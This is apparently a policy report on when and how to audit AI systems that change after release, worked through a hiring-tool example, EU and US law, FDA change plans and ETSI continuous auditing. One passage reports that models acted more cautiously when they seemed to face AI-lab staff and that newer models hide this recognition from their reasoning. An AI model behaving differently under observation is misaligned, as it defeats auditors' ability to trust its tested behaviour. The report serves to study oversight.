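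Ferrario also notes that the Act has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. Suppose the software company sells the hiring tool to two employers under different names and with slightly different settings. If an auditor finds bias in one, must the company correct the other? Is a favourable audit of one evidence about the other? Ferrario would again compare purpose, requirements and current performance, and have the auditor record any that differ. The paper is a conceptual argument, and nobody has tried the procedure on a real dispute.

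### Systems that keep learning

Article 43(4) has an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. Most hiring tools built on a rented language model do not qualify, because replacing one fixed model with another is not learning. The exception could become relevant if the software company added a ranking component that adjusts itself every night based on which applicants recruiters choose to interview.

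The company cannot predict what the component will learn, but it can describe the learning method in advance and promise that the women's impact ratio will stay between 0.8 and 1. It is unclear whether the company has then "foreseen" a drift from 0.95 to 0.82, which is within that range.

On a broad reading of the exception, the provider has determined a change in advance if the result stays within the documented bounds. Schnurr leans towards this reading, as long as the provider anticipated and assessed the performance changes and they stay within the limits of the risk assessment. On a narrower reading, the provider must have determined the change itself, and setting bounds is not enough. The Act does not settle the matter, but the broad reading fits the purpose of the exception better, since a system would hardly be learning if the provider could specify its every change beforehand.

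Even so, a bound protects people only against changes in the quality it covers. If the company set a bound for sex alone, the tool could come to reject far more older women while staying within the plan. The most defensible answer is that a provider has foreseen drift only in the qualities it measured and assessed, and that any other effect on compliance must be tested under the third question.

Ferrario considers it untenable to anticipate and assess every permissible change, especially for generative AI. Nannini and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion about AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They argue that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. The same reasoning applies to the nightly ranking component, because without a stored copy of each night's version and its test results,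 the company could not show that the tool had stayed within its bounds.

### General-purpose models

The May replacement began with the AI developer, and the rule on substantial modification does not apply to the developer's model. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose and has not gone through a conformity assessment, so there is no assessed baseline. The Act has separate rules for providers of these models, and the main question about changes is who counts as the provider.

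Schnurr notes that under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model. If the modifying company cannot find out or estimate that figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) for models with systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

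Few software companies will come near this threshold. Suppose the maker of the hiring tool trains a model of 100 billion parameters further on 100,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A third of 10²⁵ is more than 50,000 times that amount, but training on that many CVs could easily change which applicants the model favours. The threshold is a sensible way to spare small firms the duties of a model developer, but an auditor should not use it to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed.

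The guidelines treat a developer's own updates differently. A model's lifecycle starts with its large initial training run and includes any changes the same developer makes afterwards. An AI developer could therefore retrain its model extensively without legally creating a new model, even if the update made the hiring tool built on it a new system.

For the most capable models, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, adds duties that an update can trigger. Signing it is voluntary. Meta declined, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains these duties. A signatory gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must update the report when it has reason to believe something has materially undermined this explanation, such as further training, new tools or a serious incident. If the signatory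 is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed.

The Code also requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, as well as testing the models themselves. A signatory may go without outside evaluators in two cases: if it searched properly and found none qualified, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Many updates could fall under the second exception, and the signatory makes the initial case that an update qualifies.

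These duties would do little for the employer. The Code's systemic risks include help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and loss of human control. An update could lower women's scores without changing any of these risks. The full report also goes to the AI Office, not to the companies that build products on the model.

### Change plans that a regulator approves in advance

US medical-device law has a more developed way to plan for updates. A manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. It can then make the planned changes without a new application for each. Ferrario and Hatherley trace the idea to an FDA framework that paired a list of expected changes with a protocol for making them safely. Congress gave the plans an explicit legal basis in December 2022.

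The FDA's guidance divides a plan into three parts. First, the manufacturer describes the specific changes it intends to make, which must keep the device within its intended use. Second, it explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update to users, and it sets the scores that a new version must reach to be released under the plan. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

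A plan for the hiring tool might allow the software company to move to newer snapshots from the same developer. Before each move, the company would run the same 2,000 test CVs and require an impact ratio of at least 0.8 for every combination of sex and age group. If older women had a ratio of 0.78, the company would have to keep the old snapshot or seek a new approval. A careful provider could write a similar plan into its first assessment under the AI Act. The main difference is that the FDA examines a medical manufacturer's plan before approving it, while only the software company would examine its own.

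An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. It shows the user how to move the probe and checks whether the image is good enough. The FDA authorised it together with a change control plan in February 2020, almost three years before Congress legislated on such plans.

There is much less evidence about what happens after approval. The FDA's public summaries can show that a device has a plan, but manufacturers record the changes it covers in their own quality systems and do not have to apply again. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the authorisations alone how many updates a manufacturer has released under a plan, how many candidate versions failed the tests, or whether patients did better afterwards. The plans show that a regulator can approve a procedure for future changes, but they do not yet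 show that the procedure keeps devices safe.

A well-tested update to one system can also cause problems in another that relies on it. Schnurr imagines a hospital in which one system estimates the risk of surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient on the ward. The first system's provider retrains it under a declared change plan, making it more accurate for older patients. The second system now receives scores that mean something slightly different from those its developers tested it on, and it may miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system is likely to need a new assessment, because the change to the first was planned and nobody changed the second. A hiring tool that passes its scores to a separate interview-scheduling system could cause the same problem.

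## Choosing when to audit again

Suppose the AI developer replaces the model behind the hiring tool every six weeks and the auditor comes once a year. The audited version is in use for 6 of the 52 weeks. During the other 46, employers use about eight later versions in turn.

Six weeks is the best case, possible only if the auditor tests a version on its release day and reports the same day. If the audit falls at a random point in a version's life, the version has three weeks left on average. If the auditor also needs four weeks to write the report, two-thirds of reports will describe a version that has already been replaced.

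The result depends heavily on whether the tool calls the model through an alias or a snapshot. The alias "deepseek-chat" moved to a new release about every eight weeks, but the GPT-4.1 snapshot will have lasted 21 months, long enough for a yearly audit to cover a full year. The calculation also counts only version changes, but some findings remain true after an update, and others stop being true while the version name stays the same.

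An auditor can return on fixed dates, after certain changes, or never quite leave, because software keeps checking the system.

| | Fixed dates | Change triggers | Continuous checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the audit | The employer or software company, before the old audit expires | Whoever learns of the change, usually the provider | Software that the provider runs |
| What it costs | One full audit per period, easy to budget | One audit per qualifying change, hard to budget | A lot to set up, then little per check |
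| What it misses | Updates between dates | Changes that nobody reports or that stay below the threshold | Harms that no metric covers |
| How failure shows | A valid report describes a model that is no longer in use | No audit takes place, as if nothing had changed | The status stays "compliant" while complaints arrive |

### New York City's yearly bias audits

Local Law 144 has the best-documented yearly schedule for AI audits. The law took effect in July 2023 and requires employers to have the tool audited, publish a summary and notify candidates. According to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), the summary must include the data sources and the impact ratios for different groups, and penalties start at $500 for a first violation. An inspector can easily check whether an employer met the deadline by reading the date on its website.

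For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 (about 5 per cent) and the required notices from only 13 (about 3 per cent). An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law or may not use a tool that the law covers, and an outsider usually can't tell which, so these figures are not compliance rates.

Broader searches also found few audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 published in the law's first six months. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 and describe extensive difficulties locating them.

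The New York State Comptroller then examined the city department that enforces the law. In the December 2025 review, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one, and the review made 13 recommendations.

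According to the Comptroller's announcement, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble with employers that did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. This is a serious weakness in a scheme that relies on publication, because inspectors who check posted reports for faults will miss employers that post none. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department's reviews of the bias audits were inadequate. The department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

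### Late audits and missing audits

These are all failures of enforcement that could have happened even if no model had ever changed. In a failure of timing, the employer commissions the audit when it is due, posts the summary and notifies every candidate, but nobody tests the May update until the following March.

The New York figures count missing audits and notices, but don't show whether employers were still using the versions that auditors had examined. They are good evidence against waiting for employers to come forward, but almost no evidence on whether a year between audits is too long. The city could find the missing audits by hiring more inspectors, but that would not fix the timing, because an employer that has replaced its model since an audit ten months ago has still met the deadline.

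The city's data rules can also make a recent change harder to detect. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors must use historical data from the employer's own use of the tool or, in some circumstances, from other employers' use. With a new model every six weeks, a year of shortlists combines results from about nine versions.

Suppose the tool shortlists 40 per cent of men throughout the year. It shortlists 34 per cent of women under each of the first eight versions and 28 per cent under the ninth, with equal numbers of applicants each time. The women's average is

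(8 × 34 + 28) / 9 = 33.3 per cent,

so the published impact ratio is 33.3 / 40 = 0.83. Under the version now in use, it is 28 / 40 = 0.70. New York sets no minimum ratio, but an employer that applied the customary 0.8 would conclude that the tool had passed. Historical data still has an advantage over test CVs, because it shows how the tool treated real people. An auditor with a reliable version record could keep that advantage and report each version separately.

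A known date also gives the software company time to prepare. It could choose its most cautious settings for the weeks before the audit and postpone riskier changes until April.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform pays an independent auditor to check whether it has met its duties under the Act. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* lists the Act as an example of an audit mandate and notes that what it means to "audit" an AI often remains vague.

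Under the Act, the European Commission names the platforms that must be audited, so anyone can notice if a report is missing. New York has no such list of employers that use hiring tools.

The timing also differs, because each report covers a stated period. This makes the process more like an audit of company accounts than a test of one version. The auditor can ask how the platform handled every change to its recommendation algorithm during the year, including changes it later reversed. But users have already lived with those changes by the time the auditor reports. The Act partly makes up for this by separately requiring the platform to assess its own risks every year and before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Such a launch doesn't trigger an outside audit, which still happens once a year.

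### Audits triggered by a change

The legal rule on substantial modification is one kind of change trigger, but it mostly leaves providers to judge whether a change is big enough to count. Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do | Example in the hiring tool |
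|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A shift beyond a set threshold on benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full | The new model in May does far better on the benchmarks |
| Drift | A shift beyond a set threshold in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation | The model more often returns scores in the wrong format |
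| Component | A change to instructions, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, the computing budget per answer or the way the system splits text into tokens | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period | The software company adds "prefer recent experience" |

The graded consequences keep costs down, since nine updates a year need not require nine full audits. But the scheme suits general-purpose models better than hiring tools. The instruction to prefer recent experience could lower the scores of parents returning to work, and the scheme would require only a log entry. An auditor of the hiring tool would need a stricter rule, such as rerunning the 2,000 test CVs after every disclosed component change.

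The deadline for reporting changes also matters. If the developer has 30 days to disclose a change and the tool scores 1,000 applicants a week, the changed system could score more than 4,000 people before the employer hears of it. Advance notice would let the auditor test the change before it affected anyone.

### Relying on providers to announce changes

Usually, only the provider knows when a model has changed. Facchini therefore argues that the law should require providers to announce the events that change a model, and that auditors should return after those events instead of at a fixed interval. For example, a law could require a new audit whenever a provider announces that it will retire a model. Contracts would need clauses on notice and stability to support such a duty.

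Earlier proposals for continuous auditing gave the task to the organisation that uses the system. Facchini objects that when the model is rented, that organisation neither makes the change nor sees when it happens. In the meantime, the employer can still treat a retirement notice, a redirect or a changed fingerprint as a reason to call the auditor, not as a matter for the IT department alone. Facchini also places the burden of proof on whoever claims that an old audit result is still valid.

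Announcements are much more useful for some changes than for others. In the documents that Facchini examined, replacements and retirements had dates, but changes to how a provider serves the same model generally did not. An employer that read Google's changelog on 8 October 2026 could have ordered an audit of Gemini 3.8 Flash that day, but OpenAI mentions its infrastructure changes without dating them, so employers could not have timed an audit to them. A duty to announce would have to cover changes in how a model is served explicitly, and fingerprint tests would still be needed to catch providers that did not comply.

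Current changelogs are a poor basis for triggering a new audit. Eight of the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored keep one, but only three or four (the paper gives both figures) use it to describe changes in how an existing model behaves. Two identify safety-relevant changes, and two publish a machine-readable log. An employer relying on changelogs would learn about new models and prices much more reliably than about a stricter filter.

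A failed trigger leaves no visible sign, whereas a missed yearly audit leaves an expired report that anyone can point to. An employer that has received no announcement cannot tell whether the model is stable or the provider has not disclosed a change.

### Who sets the threshold, and how to game it

Whoever sets the threshold largely decides how often the auditor returns. The software company has a reason to set it high, and an auditor who charges for each visit has a reason to set it low. A regulator has neither incentive but knows less about the system. Abraham and Bucknall treat the choice as normative and leave it open. They expect providers to resist firm thresholds, which would raise compliance costs, lead to more audits and limit providers' freedom to make changes quietly. Similar rules in aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices show that this approach can work in technical industries,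 but they don't show where to set the thresholds for AI.

A provider can pass a fixed test without meeting the standard being tested. If the software company knows the 2,000 test CVs, it can adjust the tool to score those CVs fairly without making it fair to other applicants. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders tests that the provider never sees. They accept that neither would eliminate the problem.

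A provider can also divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a new audit is due whenever an update lowers the women's impact ratio by more than 0.03. The ratio starts at 0.875, and each of eight updates lowers it by 0.015. No single update sets off the trigger, but the ratio ends at

0.875 − 8 × 0.015 = 0.755,

below the 0.8 limit. If the rule compares each version with the last audited one, the third update sets off the trigger, because the total fall has reached 0.045. This costs nothing extra as long as someone kept the audited results.

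The choice of metric can also let a problem go unnoticed, even when the provider is honest. In Facchini's audit, a trigger based only on the amounts given to funded founders would have shown DeepSeek's change of model as an improvement. For the hiring tool, a trigger should cover both the scores and the shortlist.

### An audit's shelf life

An auditor can also decide in advance what would make each finding expire. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of an audit may mislead in some respects within days or weeks. Their remedy is to give findings a shelf life that depends on stated conditions. In the hiring case, the March report could include these:

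- The fairness figures hold while the model snapshot, instructions, filters and shortlisting cut-off stay the same.
- The finding on human oversight holds while recruiters work with the version whose weaknesses they know.
- The finding that the company lawfully obtained its development CVs holds for those CVs only.

When the model changes in May, the findings on fairness and oversight expire, but the finding about the CVs remains valid. The auditor can then repeat only the work on fairness and oversight. Employers reading the report can also tell which findings are still valid, which they couldn't do if the whole report had a single expiry date.

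Someone has to check that the conditions for relying on an audit report still hold. If the software company calls the model through an alias and saves no version identifiers, the condition on the snapshot could fail without anyone noticing. A sensible report would therefore also have an expiry date.

Brundage and colleagues also match the schedule to the speed of change. They recommend periodic in-depth assessments for slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, extra reviews after new releases or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration. They wrote for the leading AI developers, but the same approach works for the hiring tool, because its model might change within six weeks and a complaints procedure rarely does.

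### Continuous checks under ETSI TS 104 008

Sabou (2024) described AI audits as manual, laborious and mostly one-off, and the methods for continuous auditing as immature. In January 2026, the European standards body ETSI published a detailed method in TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). In its announcement, ETSI (2026) called traditional point-in-time audits "no longer sufficient" and presented the method as support for the AI Act's monitoring duties. The Act does not require anyone to use it.

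The method has six steps:

1. **Scoping.** The provider lists every requirement that applies to the system, from laws, standards, its own policies and customers. Where requirements conflict, law comes first, followed by harmonised standards and then industry practice and internal policy.
2. **Operationalisation.** The provider identifies the risks behind each requirement and chooses metrics, thresholds, measurement methods and a frequency for each check. It must justify each pass mark by the system's intended use. The result is a specification that people can read and software can carry out.
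3. **Measurement.** Software collects evidence from sources such as logs, model weights, configuration files and samples of output. It does so at set intervals, after events such as a drop in performance, and whenever the provider deploys a new model.
4. **Comparison.** Software compares the measurements with the thresholds and lists any failures.
5. **Status.** A report marks the system as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant and links each result to its evidence. If the system fails, the earlier status must be revoked or adjusted.
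6. **Correction.** The provider fixes the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the fix worked.

The ETSI method combines fixed dates with triggers and uses software for the routine work. Interested parties approve the measurement plan at the start and again only after significant changes to the system, its data or the requirements.

For the hiring tool, the software company could start from the AI Act's rules on bias and identify the risk that older women receive unfairly low scores. It could set a minimum impact ratio of 0.8 for every combination of sex and age group, and run the 2,000 test CVs every Monday and before each release. The check before release would miss the change in May, because the AI developer deployed the new model without a release by the software company. The Monday run would detect a fall in the ratio within a week.

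ETSI also describes how the AI developer could publish its model's status through an interface that software can read, so that the software company's system could include that status in its own assessment. This would help only if the developer took part and the published status covered something relevant to hiring.

### Two examples from the specification

The specification contains two invented examples. In the first, a support assistant summarises customers' messages and might reveal personal data. The provider scans replies and logs every week and after each deployment, and allows personal data in at most 0.5 per cent of them. The scan finds 0.3 per cent, so the assistant passes. The engineers chose 0.5 per cent because the scanner sometimes raises false alarms, which makes a limit of zero impractical. This explanation is reasonable, but if the assistant wrote 100,000 replies a week, 500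 of them could expose someone's data and it would still pass. The measured rate also leaves out any leaks the scanner misses.

In the second example, a model forecasts demand for a retailer, and the provider checks whether current data still resembles the training data. The metric is the population stability index. The provider sorts the data into groups, and for each group takes its share in the training data, p, and its share now, q. The index is

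PSI = sum of (q − p) × ln(q / p) over all groups.

It is zero when the shares are identical. In the example, the system fails because its value of 0.27 is above the limit of 0.20, and the provider has just over a week to retrain the model and adjust how it prepares the data.

The same index could monitor the hiring tool's applicants. Suppose 50 per cent of the development CVs came from people with under five years' experience, 30 per cent from people with five to fifteen, and 20 per cent from people with more. This month the shares are 30, 30 and 40 per cent. Then

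PSI = (−0.2 × ln 0.6) + 0 + (0.2 × ln 2) = 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.24,

which is above 0.20. The company would learn that its applicants had changed, but not whether the tool treated them fairly. The May update would not move the index at all, because the same kinds of people would still be applying. A continuous check on the wrong quantity can run every day and miss the most important change of the year.

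### False alarms and costs

Frequent checks on live data also raise false alarms. Suppose the tool's true selection rates are 35 per cent for women and 40 per cent for men, a ratio of 0.875, and 100 women and 100 men apply each week. The weekly ratio would fall below 0.8 by chance in about three weeks out of ten. Employers would soon learn to ignore a status that changed that often. The company could combine several weeks of applicants, which would delay warnings, or rely on the fixed test CVs, which do not vary from week to week. ETSI requires providers to identify the sources of uncertainty in their measurements, and recommends that they quantify the variation or otherwise document it.

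The specification gives no prices, but its prerequisites suggest a high initial cost. An organisation needs people who understand both the law and the technology, equipment for constant monitoring, an AI training programme and a named person responsible for each system's risks. A large software company may already have most of these. A small one could find a yearly audit much cheaper, though it could reuse parts of the set-up for similar systems.

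There is little evidence yet of how well the method works. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) applied it to a system that answers questions about medical images, using part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices from a group of notified bodies. This shows that engineers can turn some written guidelines into automated measurements, but not that the method catches harmful updates in a commercial product or that employers and regulators act on the results.

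The trial was not independent either. Knoblauch works at Fraunhofer FOKUS, a research institute that played a key role in writing the specification, according to the institute's *Continuous auditing of AI systems in accordance with the EU AI Act*. Knoblauch and Großmann have since proposed extending the method to general-purpose models, where it would produce a "continuously valid" declaration of conformity, an ambitious aim given the method's small public record.

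### Combining the schedules

An example with invented prices shows why a combination may be the best choice. Suppose a full audit costs 100 units, an automated run costs 1, and setting up the equipment for automated runs costs 150. The developer updates the model nine times in the year, and two of the updates cross a threshold that requires a full audit.

| Schedule | Cost in the first year | Longest wait before a test of a new version |
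|---|---|---|
| One yearly audit | 100 | Almost a year |
| A full audit after each update | 900 | Depends on when the developer announces it |
| One yearly audit, 52 weekly runs and two triggered audits | 100 + 52 + 200 + 150 = 502 | One week |

The combined schedule costs about five times as much as the yearly audit but little more than half as much as auditing every update. However, seven of the nine updates get only an automated check. For those seven, no outsider assesses whether the new version's explanations make sense to a rejected applicant or whether recruiters can still spot its mistakes.

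The full yearly audit should therefore stay even where the automated checks are good. That is when auditors can ask whether the metrics still measure the right things, and read complaints from applicants who were counted as fairly treated in every weekly check.

### Does an outsider still audit?

Under ETSI's method, three kinds of assessment can follow the automated report. In a self-assessment, the provider reviews the results and records its own status. In a third-party assessment, the provider shares the results and evidence with an outside body, which reaches its own conclusion. For certification, an accredited body examines the report and evidence from either of the other two. ETSI suggests that certification could produce a "living certificate", which the certifier's software renews or revokes as new data arrives.

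In all three cases, the provider defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and thresholds, maintains the measuring equipment and oversees the measurements. The outside body assesses the evidence it receives according to the documented rules and can, "where applicable", verify or formally accept the scope and metrics. The provider is liable for the integrity of its evidence, but that liability doesn't give the outside body a way to detect false data.

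Brundage and colleagues set a higher standard, under which auditors can define metrics and criteria themselves instead of merely validating the company's choices. For example, an auditor who received a weekly impact ratio for men and women could also demand one for older women.

An auditor can rely on the provider's data and still carry out a real audit. Financial auditors work from a company's own books, but they also count the stock and confirm balances with the bank. The auditor of the hiring tool could similarly send secret test CVs through an ordinary employer's account and compare the scores with those the software company reports.

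The auditor could also test whether the logs are complete. Suppose the software company leaves 5 per cent of applicants out of its records. The auditor takes 50 names at random from an employer's own list of applicants and looks for each one in the logs. The chance that all 50 are there is about

0.95⁵⁰ = 0.08,

so the check would expose the gap about 92 per cent of the time. It needs only the employer's cooperation and a few hours' work, and the software company cannot prepare for it because it does not know which names the auditor will choose.

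An outsider who can make such checks and reject a metric or threshold is still auditing the system, but one who receives only a status and evidence the provider chose is reviewing the provider's audit. Such a review can catch calculation errors or an unjustified threshold, but an employer should not pay for it or trust it as if the reviewer had tested the tool.

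## Who audits, with what access and independence

The auditor needs permission to send secret CVs or search the logs for 50 names, and neither check is worth much if the auditor would lose the client by reporting a bad result. What an audit can establish about an updated model therefore depends on what the auditor is allowed to see, and on who chooses, pays and can dismiss the auditor.

### Four levels of access

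Suppose the auditor of the hiring tool hears in June that women's scores have fallen since March. Each additional level of access would let the auditor investigate further.

| Access | What the auditor can use | A claim it can support | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The API that customers call | The tool scores women lower than it did in March | The cause, and whether the AI developer knew |
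| Internal documents | Test reports, change records, release approvals | By its own records, the developer tested the May model for bias | Whether the records are complete and true |
| Weights and logs | Stored versions and records of which one answered each request | The fall began on the day the new weights went live | Why the developer released them |
| Staff and premises | Interviews, meetings, internal tools | Engineers saw the fall and judged it acceptable, or nobody looked | What happens at firms the auditor does not visit, such as the software company |

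An auditor who tests a model through its public interface need not take the developer's word for the result, although some providers' terms restrict benchmarking. However, the model may behave differently under test. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes an August 2026 experiment by Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab. The researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only who the model seemed to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but with apparent employees of AI labs, the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do, so an auditor who reads the reasoning would miss the recognition.

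Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors must sample a model's behavior when it has no cues that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use do not reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors have to test an updated model before its release, because nobody can sample real use of a version that has no users yet. After release, samples from the logs can show whether the model treats real applicants as it treated the test CVs.

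Chiodo also thinks that people matter more than files. He argues that an auditor with a million documents can get no more done than one with none. That is an exaggeration, but the point applies well to updates. A developer's change records may list thousands of entries between March and May, but an engineer who worked on the release could point to the few that affect how the model reads a CV.

Outsiders with deep access may leak the developer's trade secrets, and answering their questions takes up staff time. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, ran workshops with 39 experts, some from AI companies, and its *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a matrix of the risks of each type of access. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement.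 They also suggest having an AI summarise material that is too sensitive to share, but the auditor would then need a reason to trust the summary.

### What the assurance levels require

Two audits can reach the same one-line verdict even if the auditors had very different access. To let readers tell such audits apart, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI, which they define as systems no more than a year behind the most capable ones.

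| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess mainly one system's properties, relying heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
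| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The assurance level describes how much the auditor had to take on trust, so an auditor can still conclude in an AAL-2 report that a company is careless. Higher levels require more access, which may include the model's internals, training processes, records of governance, how computing power is allocated, and staff interviews.

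An AAL-1 audit of the March model gives an employer almost nothing to rely on after May. An AAL-2 audit could support a more durable claim, such as that the developer tests every new version for bias before release, but even a well-run company can release a bad update. Only an AAL-4 audit would fully rule out the possibility that the developer showed the auditor one model and sold another. Attested hardware could help make such audits possible, and Brundage and colleagues want governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research and trials.

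### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who works inside the company can learn of a new version before customers do. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. To make the slowdown verifiable, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier AI companies. Krywko reports that the evaluators would have access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, and the right to publish.

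Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with five conditions. One is that evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, which is close to what Amodei proposed. The signatories also ask companies to embed several organisations with different expertise, each with full editorial control over its reports.

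Amodei and the signatories differ on redaction. Anthropic would keep the right to redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The signatories accept only temporary redactions to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Their list omits legal privilege, and a company can call many things proprietary. A full account of a security weakness could help attackers, so Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that a company that reserves a right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". But a company that decides alone what to redact can remove the evidence behind a finding and leave outsiders with only the evaluator's word.

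The letter's remaining condition is protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. An announcement can't prove that a company will meet this condition, because it is tested when an evaluator publishes something that costs the company money.

Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called embedding auditors in the companies they audit "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". As Chiodo describes it, the auditors would get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and find it harder to criticise people who had become friends. Bank regulators face the same problem when they station examiners inside large banks, and rotating the examiners is one way to limit it.

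An evaluator assigned to check the pace of AI development would have no reason to look at how a new model scores women's CVs. An embedded evaluator could have run the hiring tests on the May model in April, but only if the evaluator's scope included them.

### Do companies change anything afterwards?

Finding a fault does little for applicants if the developer leaves it in place. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler looked for evidence of what companies did after evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

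Most of those findings needed no response, so the researchers kept only the 211 that were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could pose a credible hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86 per cent), they found no specific and proportionate public response from the developer.

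A company counted as having responded only if it announced a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and credited the outside finding. A developer that fixed a reported fault in the next version without mentioning the report would count as not having responded. The 86 per cent is therefore the share of findings with no public evidence of a response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower. For the other 25 findings, a company announced a remedy, but that does not show that the remedy worked.

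Updates make this harder to resolve, because the developer may have replaced the faulty model by the time an evaluator publishes. Unless someone repeats the test on the successor, nobody outside the company knows whether the fault is gone. The researchers compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and concluded that formal mechanisms for response, verification and follow-up could make companies react more consistently. Governments were not much more responsive than companies. The researchers documented some effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one of those involved binding action.

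Most of these evaluators had no power to require a response to their findings. A contract for the hiring tool could provide that power at little cost by requiring the software company to reply to each adverse finding within 30 days and pay to repeat the failed test.

### US laws and proposals

Since 2025, several US states have passed laws on frontier AI or on its auditors, but only Illinois requires developers to get a yearly outside audit.

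| State measure | Outside audits | What an update triggers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) and New York's RAISE Act | No yearly audit | No audit |
| Illinois's SB 315 (2026) | Every year from 2028, for large frontier developers | A new transparency report, but no new audit |
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | Standards for auditors and a state register of them | Nothing; they regulate auditors |
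| Virginia's HB 797 (2026) | A study of how to license auditors | Nothing |

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from a Carnegie Endowment writing group, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), from the law firm Skadden, compares the three and says Illinois goes significantly further by requiring a yearly audit. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*).

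The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has published and followed a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and assesses its internal controls in detail. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may require the auditor to read the material on its premises and may forbid note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it as far as secrecy allows.

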